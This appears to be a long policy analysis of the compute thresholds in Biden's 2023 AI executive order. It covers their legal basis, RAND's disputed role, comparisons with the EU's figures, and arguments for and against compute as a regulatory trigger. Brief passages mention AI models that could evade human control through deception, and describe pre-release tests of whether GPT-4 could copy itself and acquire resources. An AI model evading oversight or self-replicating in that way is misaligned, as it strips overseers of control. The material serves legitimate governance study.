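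The White House therefore already had staff with experience of writing compute figures into rules when it began work on the order. They also knew that such figures were hard to get right. Buchanan said he would love "mulligans", or second attempts, on the technical parameters of the chip controls. The order allowed for revision by telling the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The numbers in the order applied only until the department set those conditions.

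### Why the order asked for reports

A president can direct the Commerce Department, but he needs authority from an existing law to impose new duties on a private company. Congress had passed no such law for advanced AI, so the drafters relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested to the Senate in April.

The drafters worded the order to fit the Act's focus on national defence. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), section 4.2 gives the purpose of the reporting rules as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for powerful general models that could threaten security, or that had shown an intent to do so. The companies would have to report on:

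- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of safety tests, and what they had done to reduce the risks

Anyone with a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so officials could learn of a large run before it started.

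The legal basis helps explain why the order required reports and not licences. Section 705 of the Act lets officials demand information but does not let them withhold permission to train or release a model. Buchanan said in June 2024 that the authority "doesn't limit what they can develop". He said the government had no power to require companies to make their AI systems more secure, and called what it could compel "ultimately a congressional question".

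The law was probably not the only reason. In the same interview, Buchanan said he did not want the government to limit AI's potential unduly. According to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a December event, he also said the administration had tried to take "a light touch", including in the order. But an official defending a finished policy has an incentive to present its limits as deliberate, so his remarks do not settle whether the White House would have chosen licences if it had had the power.

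The testing requirement was also weaker than some descriptions suggested. Until NIST issued testing guidance, the order asked companies only for the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests could have truthfully reported that it had no results. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, a report from the signing, said that companies "must perform safety tests". Buchanan said officials would base their questions to companies on the NIST guidance, and he thought companies would change their procedures as a result.

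For cloud providers, the drafters used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. They relied on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities.

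Microsoft and the signatories of the reply to the UK review had wanted sellers of computing power to identify all their very large customers, foreign or not. The order limited this duty to foreign customers, which fits the law behind it. If an American company rented the same chips for the same training run, its provider would not have to report it under these rules, but the developer's own duty to report would still apply.

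Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Platformer wrote that the government was regulating the industry "largely on its own terms", because the order added paperwork but few obstacles. It quoted Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who found "a glaring absence of transparency requirements". The reports would go to officials, not the public, and Buchanan said the government had no authority to make companies publish information about their training data. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a 2024 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, complained that the order was too broad and turned dozens of agencies into "a massive posse".

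Relying on existing powers made the order quick to issue but easy to undo. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### RAND's part

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the report in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. By Cruz's account, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesperson had replied that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had said, days before the signing, that RAND helped with the drafting.

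These accounts conflict less than Cruz suggested, because an adviser who sends proposed wording is both making a recommendation and supplying a draft. Outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording ended up in the order, because neither RAND nor the White House appears to have published the drafts.

RAND staff had been writing proposals of this kind. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described an email that Alstott sent on 19 April, the day Matheny first gave Congress numerical thresholds. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said the document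 was not yet final.

The attachment to Alstott's email may have been the unsigned licensing proposal that has the same figures as Matheny's April testimony. The proposal describes the NTIA consultation as recent, and that consultation had opened six days before the email. These details suggest that the proposal was the attachment, but no source confirms it.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024. RAND does not appear to have published an answer.

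### Testing the claim about six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that Alstott had given the Senate in September 2023. He cited the testimony and the order but did not compare them point by point. The order addressed five of Alstott's six subjects, mostly with weaker requirements than he had recommended.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
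|---|---|---|
| Operators report large clusters, secure them and identify anyone running a very large computation | Operators report clusters; cloud providers would report foreign customers who train large models | Partial |
| Developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft | Developers describe the protection they have | Partial |
| Outside experts assess those models, and the government can hold back an unsafe one | Developers hand over the results of safety tests | Weak |
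| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing flaws | No safe harbour | None |
| Gene synthesis companies know their customers | A federal framework includes customer screening, with compliance tied to research funding | Partial |
| Gene synthesis companies screen orders | The same framework covers screening of DNA sequences | Close, but tied to research funding |

A developer that left its weights on a poorly protected server would have broken the rules under Alstott's plan, but it could have complied with the order by describing the server accurately. Officials would have known about the weakness, but Buchanan's remarks suggest that they could not have ordered the company to fix it.

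Alstott wanted reports from operators of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order instead set its limit by computing speed, at a level that would have taken about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach.

The order included neither the outside assessment at the center of Alstott's plan nor the power to hold back a model. If RAND's staff drafted much of section 4, either they had already reduced their demands to fit the law or someone in government removed the strongest one.

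The order resembles Matheny's April 2023 testimony more closely than Alstott's six recommendations. Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act to collect reports on large clusters, training runs and trained models, and the order used the Act for the same purpose. The order's threshold for general models, 10^26 operations, is also the figure Matheny gave in June.

This resemblance is better evidence that RAND influenced the reporting rules than the comparison Cruz chose, but it is not proof. Biden had already used the Act in 2022 to speed up the supply of infant formula, so government lawyers could have thought of it without Matheny.

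Cruz's larger charge was that section 4 was part of a plan to control speech. The reporting rules did not restrict what text a model could produce. Their closest connection to speech was the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Test results might therefore have covered some of a model's answers, but section 4.2 gave officials no power to change those answers.

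### Donors and appointments

Cruz also argued that RAND had close ties to companies that stood to benefit, and some of these ties are well documented. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. According to Politico's October article, Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

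RAND's spokesperson said the organization had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" of the Anthropic trust.

On 8 March, before either grant, Matheny urged the Senate to consider tracking AI hardware, which counts against the simplest version of the accusation. But he already had ties to the donor as the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely from 2019. The money may have gone to people who already held these views, and then helped them be heard.

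It is also hard to see how these rules would have helped Anthropic. The general threshold was higher than the compute used to train any known model, and Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to reach it and have to report its work to the government. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". Cruz weakened his argument further by wrongly calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies.

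Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a better case for concern in Politico. He feared that a network of experts backed by the same funder was steering Washington's attention from harm AI was already causing to speculative disasters. That could happen even if the funder never asked for a particular rule. The reporting section does concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. But the order as a whole also addressed present harms, with provisions on discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection.

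Matheny, then a White House official, hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to documents that became public in April 2026 and were reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The act lets the government borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month.

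Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed the law and ethics requirements, and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents show that Matheny and Buchanan had a professional connection, which would have made it easy for RAND's ideas to reach the White House. They contain little about the order itself. Matheny left government in June 2022, 16 months before Biden signed the order, and the Examiner's article is about hiring and chip export controls. Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers bore the cost of Buchanan's salary. The Examiner also acknowledged that ties to a think tank do not show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

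### Who chose the numbers

In their accounts, none of the officials names the person who put 10^26 into the order. Buchanan explained in detail why he cared about compute, but not how the drafters chose the figure. According to Cruz's summary, Politico linked RAND's staff closely to section 4 but did not report that they supplied the threshold.

RAND is still the best-documented route by which the 10^26 figure could have reached the order. Matheny and Alstott had both given Congress the figure before October, and RAND then advised the White House on the order. But "Frontier AI Regulation", whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had put the same figure into public discussion in July, and the White House was talking to those companies throughout the summer. OpenAI was also the obvious place for officials to check whether 10^26 operations exceeded GPT-4's unpublished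 training compute.

Some of the order's figures do not appear in RAND's public testimony, including the separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data and the network speed that formed part of the definition of a computing cluster. RAND may have proposed these details privately, or the drafters may have got them from government scientists or companies. The order named the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence as advisers on future technical conditions, but it gave no source for the interim ones. A full answer from RAND to Cruz's letter would have shown whether its staff had suggested these details.

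## The three compute numbers in the executive order

President Biden's order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", which its drafters defined mainly by what a model can do. In the short term, though, companies did not have to apply that definition. Section 4.2(b) set three interim thresholds, and a company only had to check whether it had passed one of them:

- 10^26 operations to train any model
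- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster

Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of these figures, so explanations of them rely on other documents and on arithmetic.

### The definition and the interim trigger

Under the text in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data that nobody has labelled
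- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added other safeguards against them.

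The last part of the definition depends on capability, so a developer would have to test a model, or predict its test results, to know whether it qualified. The Commerce Secretary could have based the lasting conditions for reporting on tests, compute or both. Until the Secretary set those conditions, the compute figures determined who had to report.

The definition and the figures could cover different models. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have met the definition if its developer's own tests showed that it could help a novice make a nerve agent, but the developer would not have had to report it under the interim conditions. A chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been reportable even if it did badly on every such test.

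The mismatch is clearest in biology models. A protein model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations is hardly a foundation model, because it has learned from narrow data and is useful for a narrow range of tasks, but the biological threshold covered it. Read literally, "any model" also included a very large model that only composed music.

### 10^26 integer or floating-point operations

The order counts "integer or floating-point operations", where integers are whole numbers. Including integers made no practical difference in 2023, when developers trained models almost entirely with floating-point numbers. It was probably meant to stop a developer who later learned to train with integers from claiming to have used no floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommended that the EU use the general word "operations" for the same reason.

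The drafters counted operations rather than bit operations, which Matheny had used in April, so a developer could not get under the threshold by using numbers with fewer bits.

The order's drafters were less careful about how to count operations. The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. The usual formula counts only multiplications and additions, not assignments, which store values in memory, so a company that followed the definition literally would have reached a higher total. The order also did not specify whether to include fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of the main run's compute in most cases and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. At 14 percent, fine-tuning would have brought a main run of 9 × 10^25 operations to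 just over the 10^26 threshold.

These ambiguities mattered little in 2023 because no known model was near 10^26. By the usual formula, that many operations would train a model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, nearly ten times GPT-3's parameters and more than thirty times its training tokens. Outsiders' estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, was about a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, reported that no released model was known to exceed the threshold.

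Leading models stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations for longer than the growth of compute had suggested. Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, used about half that much by outside estimates. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two publicly available models were above 10^26 in April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked the order, and that about 30 were above 10^25.

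The rule could still have an effect, since companies also had to report planned training. Understanding AI predicted that the next generation of models from OpenAI and its competitors would exceed the threshold. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would have had to tell the Commerce Department, even if it never released the model.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects that some of the largest models were already good enough for harmful uses, yet all of them fell below the American threshold. The objection is strong if the threshold was supposed to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and better techniques after training make it stronger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model trained with GPT-4's compute could match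 a model trained with 10^26 operations but without these improvements, and still not be reportable.

The objection is weaker if the aim was early warning. Heim and Koessler thought models beyond the current frontier were the most important to include, because they may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before. They also accepted that a threshold this high could miss risky models.

### 10^23 operations for biological models

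Biological sequence models learn from the amino acid chains that make up proteins, or from DNA or RNA, much as language models learn from text. Some predict a protein's shape, and others design new proteins. The worry is that a future model could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers nearly a hundred of these models and shows that one had already passed the threshold when Biden signed the order. That model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research trained on about a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold.

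The hardware gives a rough check on the total. The researchers ran 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, which at peak speed would have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. A total of 6 × 10^23 implies utilisation of about 18 percent, which is lower than usual. At 30 percent, training would have used about 10^24 operations, and both totals are above the threshold.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold. Meta's ESM2-15B, ProtBERT and ProtT5-XXL, all protein models, and the DNA model Nucleotide Transformer had each taken at least 10^22 operations to train. Training compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have reached the threshold in little more than a year.

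The Commerce Department probably could not have made the Chinese researchers report their model. The order's separate rule for cloud companies would not have helped, because its interim conditions included the 10^26 threshold but not the 10^23 one. A foreign customer could have trained a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B on an American cloud without the provider having to report it.

No official appears to have explained why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. The simplest explanation is that biology models are smaller, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools use about 100 times less compute than general models, which would suggest a threshold of 10^24 rather than 10^23. The drafters may also have wanted a wider safety margin for models that could help cause a pandemic.

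The drafters may instead have chosen the biological threshold as they chose the general one, by taking the next power of ten above the models they knew about. Most of the leading biology models had used between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, and the paper on xTrimoPGLM-100B had appeared only that summer. If the drafters had overlooked it, 10^23 would have looked like a threshold for future models. This is a guess, but it would explain why they set the general threshold above every known model and the biological one below an existing model.

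The 10^23 threshold also covered developers with much smaller budgets. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $69 million if nothing went wrong. At the same prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $69,000. A university with 100 A100s could perform them in about four months at 30 percent utilisation. Any developer that could afford 10^26 operations could also afford to file reports, but some laboratories that could afford 10^23 could not.

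Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models. There was little research on whether more compute reliably improved them, and data quality mattered much more for specialised tools. A threshold that many small laboratories could reach would also be hard to enforce.

The word "primarily" also created a gap. The lower threshold applied only to models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", and the order did not define "primarily". Galactica-120B, a language model trained on scientific material that included protein and gene databases, took more than 10^23 operations, but biology made up less than half of its data. Epoch AI estimated that all the known protein sequences, about 7 billion, would come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer could include all of them in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up only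 14 percent. If the run took 10^25 operations, the company would not have had to report the model, though it might have performed as well as or better than smaller specialised models that had to be reported.

### 10^20 operations per second for clusters

The threshold for clusters measures speed, while the other two measure total work. Reporters sometimes confused the two measures. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, described the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion H100 chips.

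The order covered a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The network condition matters because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results. The theoretical maximum is the chips' combined peak speed, so an operator did not have to estimate how much of that capacity was used.

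A cluster at exactly the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 39 days at 30 percent utilisation. At full speed, it could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes.

The number of chips this took depended on the number format, which the order did not specify:

| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
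|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 trillion | about 320,000 |
| A100, 8-bit | 624 trillion | about 160,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 990 trillion | about 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 51,000 |
| H100, 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,000 |

The highest speed in Nvidia's datasheet assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Clark notes that sparsity generally doesn't help with training, so the words "for training AI" might have ruled out the last row. Even without that row, the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold varies by a factor of two. An operator with 100,000 H100s would have been 1 percent below the threshold by the 16-bit figure and at nearly twice the threshold by the 8-bit one.

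By any of these counts, the threshold was well above the 10,000 chips that Alstott had suggested. Probably no single data centre had enough chips to reach it in October 2023, though companies did not publish full inventories.

The cluster threshold was also high compared with the model threshold. A developer with 40,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days at 30 percent utilisation. The developer would have had to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. Officials therefore could not have relied on cluster reports to detect a hidden large run.

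The interim conditions for cloud companies made this worse, because a provider would have reported a foreign customer only if the model took more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company that rented those 40,000 chips for 97 days would have stayed outside the rule. Blue and Shankar (2024) pointed out in *Cloud Wars* that developers might also avoid it by training models on networks of scattered devices, because the rule covered only clusters in a single data centre. That was difficult in 2023, so using a smaller cluster was easier.

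### Five explanations for 10^26

Several critics called the general threshold arbitrary, including Understanding AI, *Data-Centric AI Governance* and Blue and Shankar. Blue and Shankar compared it with the rules that make banks report transactions above $10,000, and cited research finding that 95 to 98 percent of such programmes' alerts are false. The comparison does not fit the order's first year well, because no released model was known to exceed 10^26 and officials were very unlikely to have been overwhelmed with reports. But the drafters gave no reason for the figure, which invited the charge that it was arbitrary.

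Other documents suggest that the drafters may have chosen 10^26 because it was a round number above GPT-4's training compute, or because a training run of that size cost about $100 million. They also suggest that the figure could have reached the drafters through the July paper, RAND or the AI companies. More than one of these explanations could be true.

| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
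|---|---|---|
| Round number above GPT-4 | Alstott told the Senate that 10^26 was several times larger than any earlier AI system | That the order's drafters chose it for this reason |
| Cost of about $100 million | *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated this cost in July 2023 | That the drafters had a price in mind |
| The July paper | It used 10^26 as an example, three months before the order | That the drafters took the figure from it |
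| RAND's advice | RAND witnesses gave Congress the figure, and RAND advised the White House on the order | That RAND's advice included the figure |
| Company input | The White House worked with leading AI companies that summer | That any company commented on the figure |

The best-supported reason for choosing 10^26 is that it is a round number. It is the lowest power of ten above the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered a model already on sale, and 10^27 would have been nearly fifty times GPT-4's estimated compute. Two groups that wanted a round figure just above existing models could have chosen 10^26 independently. The match between RAND's testimony, the July paper and the order is therefore much weaker evidence of copying than a match on a number like 6 × 10^25 would be.

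In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener used the same reasoning for SB 1047, a bill he proposed that also used 10^26. KSL reported that he defended the figure as a clear way to exempt models that current evidence suggested "lack the ability to cause critical harm". His remark shows why a legislator might like the figure, but it is not evidence of what White House staff thought the year before.

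The cost explanation is harder to test because any number of operations has a price. Clark estimated $69 million by assuming 8-bit training at 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, and $104 million after adding 50 percent for failed runs. With 16-bit numbers, the same method gives about $140 million, or $210 million with failed runs. A price of around $100 million was therefore about right, but the threshold would have had roughly that price even if the drafters had never thought about cost.

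SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. The cost condition would have kept smaller developers outside the bill's scope as computing became cheaper. The executive order had no such condition, which weakly suggests that its drafters were not mainly thinking about price.

Of the possible routes, the one through RAND has the strongest evidence, because RAND staff advised the White House on the order. The order's wording is also slightly closer to Matheny's June testimony, which used "operations", than to the July paper, which used "FLOP". This is weak evidence, since government lawyers could easily have broadened the term themselves.

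There is much less evidence that the companies influenced the number. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the same reporter that, by general consensus, it was the best measure available. Both were talking about counting operations, and neither said where the 10^26 figure came from.

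### Lower thresholds in Europe

European negotiators were working on the AI Act at the same time and considered lower figures. They needed a way to define "very capable foundation models", a special category that the Council's presidency had proposed. Soon after Biden signed his order, Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, suggested starting at 10^24 operations, which by his count covered about ten models from seven organisations. Bas wanted a margin for improvements that arrive after release, such as better prompts and tools, but thought 10^23 too low because it would add about twenty more models, including open ones whose developers could probably not afford to comply. The EU chose 10^25, which covered GPT-4 and Inflection-2. A model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. Heim and Koessler described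 the European threshold as meant for models at the frontier and the American one as meant for models beyond it. The EU also attached heavier duties to its lower figure, including risk assessment and cybersecurity, while the order mostly required reports. Clark put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $10 million and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

The 10^26 threshold remained in use in the United States after the order ended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a later federal framework that proposed requirements for "controlled models" above the same threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use it.

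## Why the drafters chose compute over tests of capability

The drafters of the executive order defined dangerous models by their capabilities but used training compute to decide which companies had to report straight away. They never published their reasons for choosing compute. Others had been giving reasons since 2021, and Heim and Koessler later collected most of them in a long defence of compute thresholds. Critics disputed several of these reasons at the time, and evidence from 2026 has strengthened some of their objections.

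### Compute is known before training

Before starting a large training run, a company knows roughly how many operations it will take, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months and pay for them. Test results come too late to protect a model from theft during training.

The tests of 2023 were also crude. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let an Alignment Research Center team that later became the independent evaluator METR test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team found GPT-4 ineffective at this. But the testers had early versions, could not fine-tune them for the task, and never tried the version that OpenAI released, so their failure to bring out the ability did not prove that the model lacked it.

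Supporters of capability tests could answer that developers can test a model before training ends. Shevlane and his co-authors had proposed testing models during training as well as before release, and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 set a schedule for doing so. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, and at least every three months. If it had last tested a model at 10^25 operations and its methods had not changed, the fourfold rule would have required the next tests at 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. So even a company that based its precautions on capability used compute to help decide when to test.

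This is still the best reason for using compute. It supports using compute to trigger precautions and tests, but not to decide whether a model is safe.

### Which operations count

Heim and Koessler argued that compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, while many other measures have several dimensions or soon go out of date. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because with a given design and training method, using fewer operations produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful.

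Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that governments had left loopholes by not specifying well enough how to count compute. Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

One gap concerns compute used after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because, they wrote, scaling laws describe that stage and later stages usually add little compute. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator that counted every round would face constant new reports. A recital to the EU AI Act instead suggests including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by another model.

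A hypothetical developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 to produce synthetic data, and then 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

| What the regulator counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
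| All three | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that growth would soon outweigh any differences between methods. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it is weaker for a company whose models stay near the threshold for several years, or if reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total. A legislature can fix the problem by specifying which compute to count, so the objection does not justify dropping compute as the measure.

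### Whether outsiders can check it

Heim argued in 2021 that compute is easier to govern than ideas or talent because a few companies supply the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Two 2023 papers described how a government might use this.

Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March. It concerned rules on large training runs, including rules that countries might agree between themselves. Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

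1. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory.
2. Developers would keep records of every training run. An inspector who found a snapshot could demand the record behind it and check that the stated data and settings really produced those weights.
3. Governments would track the supply of chips, so that nobody could quietly collect a large untracked stock.

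Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a hidden run used 1 percent of a country's tracked chips, an inspector who picked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip from the run, provided each of the run's chips had kept a usable snapshot. Checking the training records would be harder, because nobody had a reliable way to confirm them without repeating much of the run. Shavit presented this as a problem for researchers to solve.

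Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies in a paper published in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his executive order on AI. Cloud companies would identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that officials could change, so that it kept up with the frontier and did not affect other customers. They also saw an advantage over export controls, because a chip that has left the country is hard to get back, while a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer buys or cut off access at any time.

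A cloud company can estimate a model's training compute without learning much about the model, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. But a government that wants to test a model's abilities needs access to the model itself. Heim and Koessler thought measuring compute might let companies, or even rival states, verify one another's commitments without giving away secrets.

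Later experience supports the general idea but shows how much depends on having the records. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high, even though Anthropic was one of the most closely watched companies in the industry.

Even good records of chip use do not show what the chips were used for. By 2026, AI companies used enormous numbers of chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to slow down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. In one of their examples, such research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without the slowdown and 20 percent with it. An official who saw only the company's total compute could not tell whether it had slowed down.

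They therefore propose that each company log the hours and purpose of every job run on its chips, disclose the totals and submit to audits. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. Compute can be checked, but checking it takes far more cooperation from companies than the early papers' emphasis on visible data centres might suggest.

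### Whether more compute means more danger

The most contested reason was that compute indicates what a model can do, and therefore how dangerous it is. In November 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that compute is a poor guide to an individual model's risk.

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. In their account, compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, which is high, and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The link between capability and risk is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. A model is also less dangerous if it stays on a company's servers, where the company can cut off abusive users, than if anyone can download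 it.

Hooker disputed the link between compute and capability. She pointed to smaller models that had beaten much larger ones, which she attributed to better data and training methods. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She also noted that training compute leaves out the extra computing a model does while answering, which can greatly change what it can do.

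Her comparison is less dramatic in operations than in parameters, because Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. Llama-3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B from 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula they took about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations. Still, a measure that is supposed to rank models put these two in the wrong order by a factor of five, and Meta released its model only seven months after Falcon 180B came out.

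Heim and Koessler replied that a compute threshold should only be an initial filter, and that test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They compared it with the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose. A platform that large isn't necessarily harmful, but its size is a sensible reason to assess its risks.

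They concluded from this that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more easily reversed duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The executive order mostly fits this principle because it used a crude measure to require reports, whereas a law that used the same measure to forbid a release would not.

The filter argument works well for false alarms but less well for misses. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer files a report and runs some tests, and officials can then stop scrutinizing it. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer look. The small, strong models Hooker describes could be missed this way, and so could narrow models. For example, a system that designs toxic molecules can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

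Heim and Koessler answered that other rules should cover those cases. They argued that rules on discrimination should depend on how people use a model, that rules on privacy and copyright should apply to models of every size, and that most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all. This division is reasonable, but it requires someone to write the other rules. The order's drafters did part of this by giving biology models their own threshold.

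Hooker preferred a threshold that moved automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combined several measures of performance. The index would probably rank models better than compute alone. But a developer planning a run in January would not know where that year's percentile would fall, and could not measure the performance of a model it had not yet trained. Basing the percentile on the previous year's models would let developers know the threshold in advance, but it would then lag behind the most advanced models.

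### A fixed threshold when methods improve threefold a year

Nearly everyone raised algorithmic progress as an objection to compute thresholds in 2023, including supporters such as Altman, Microsoft and the July paper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, a fall of a little under threefold a year.

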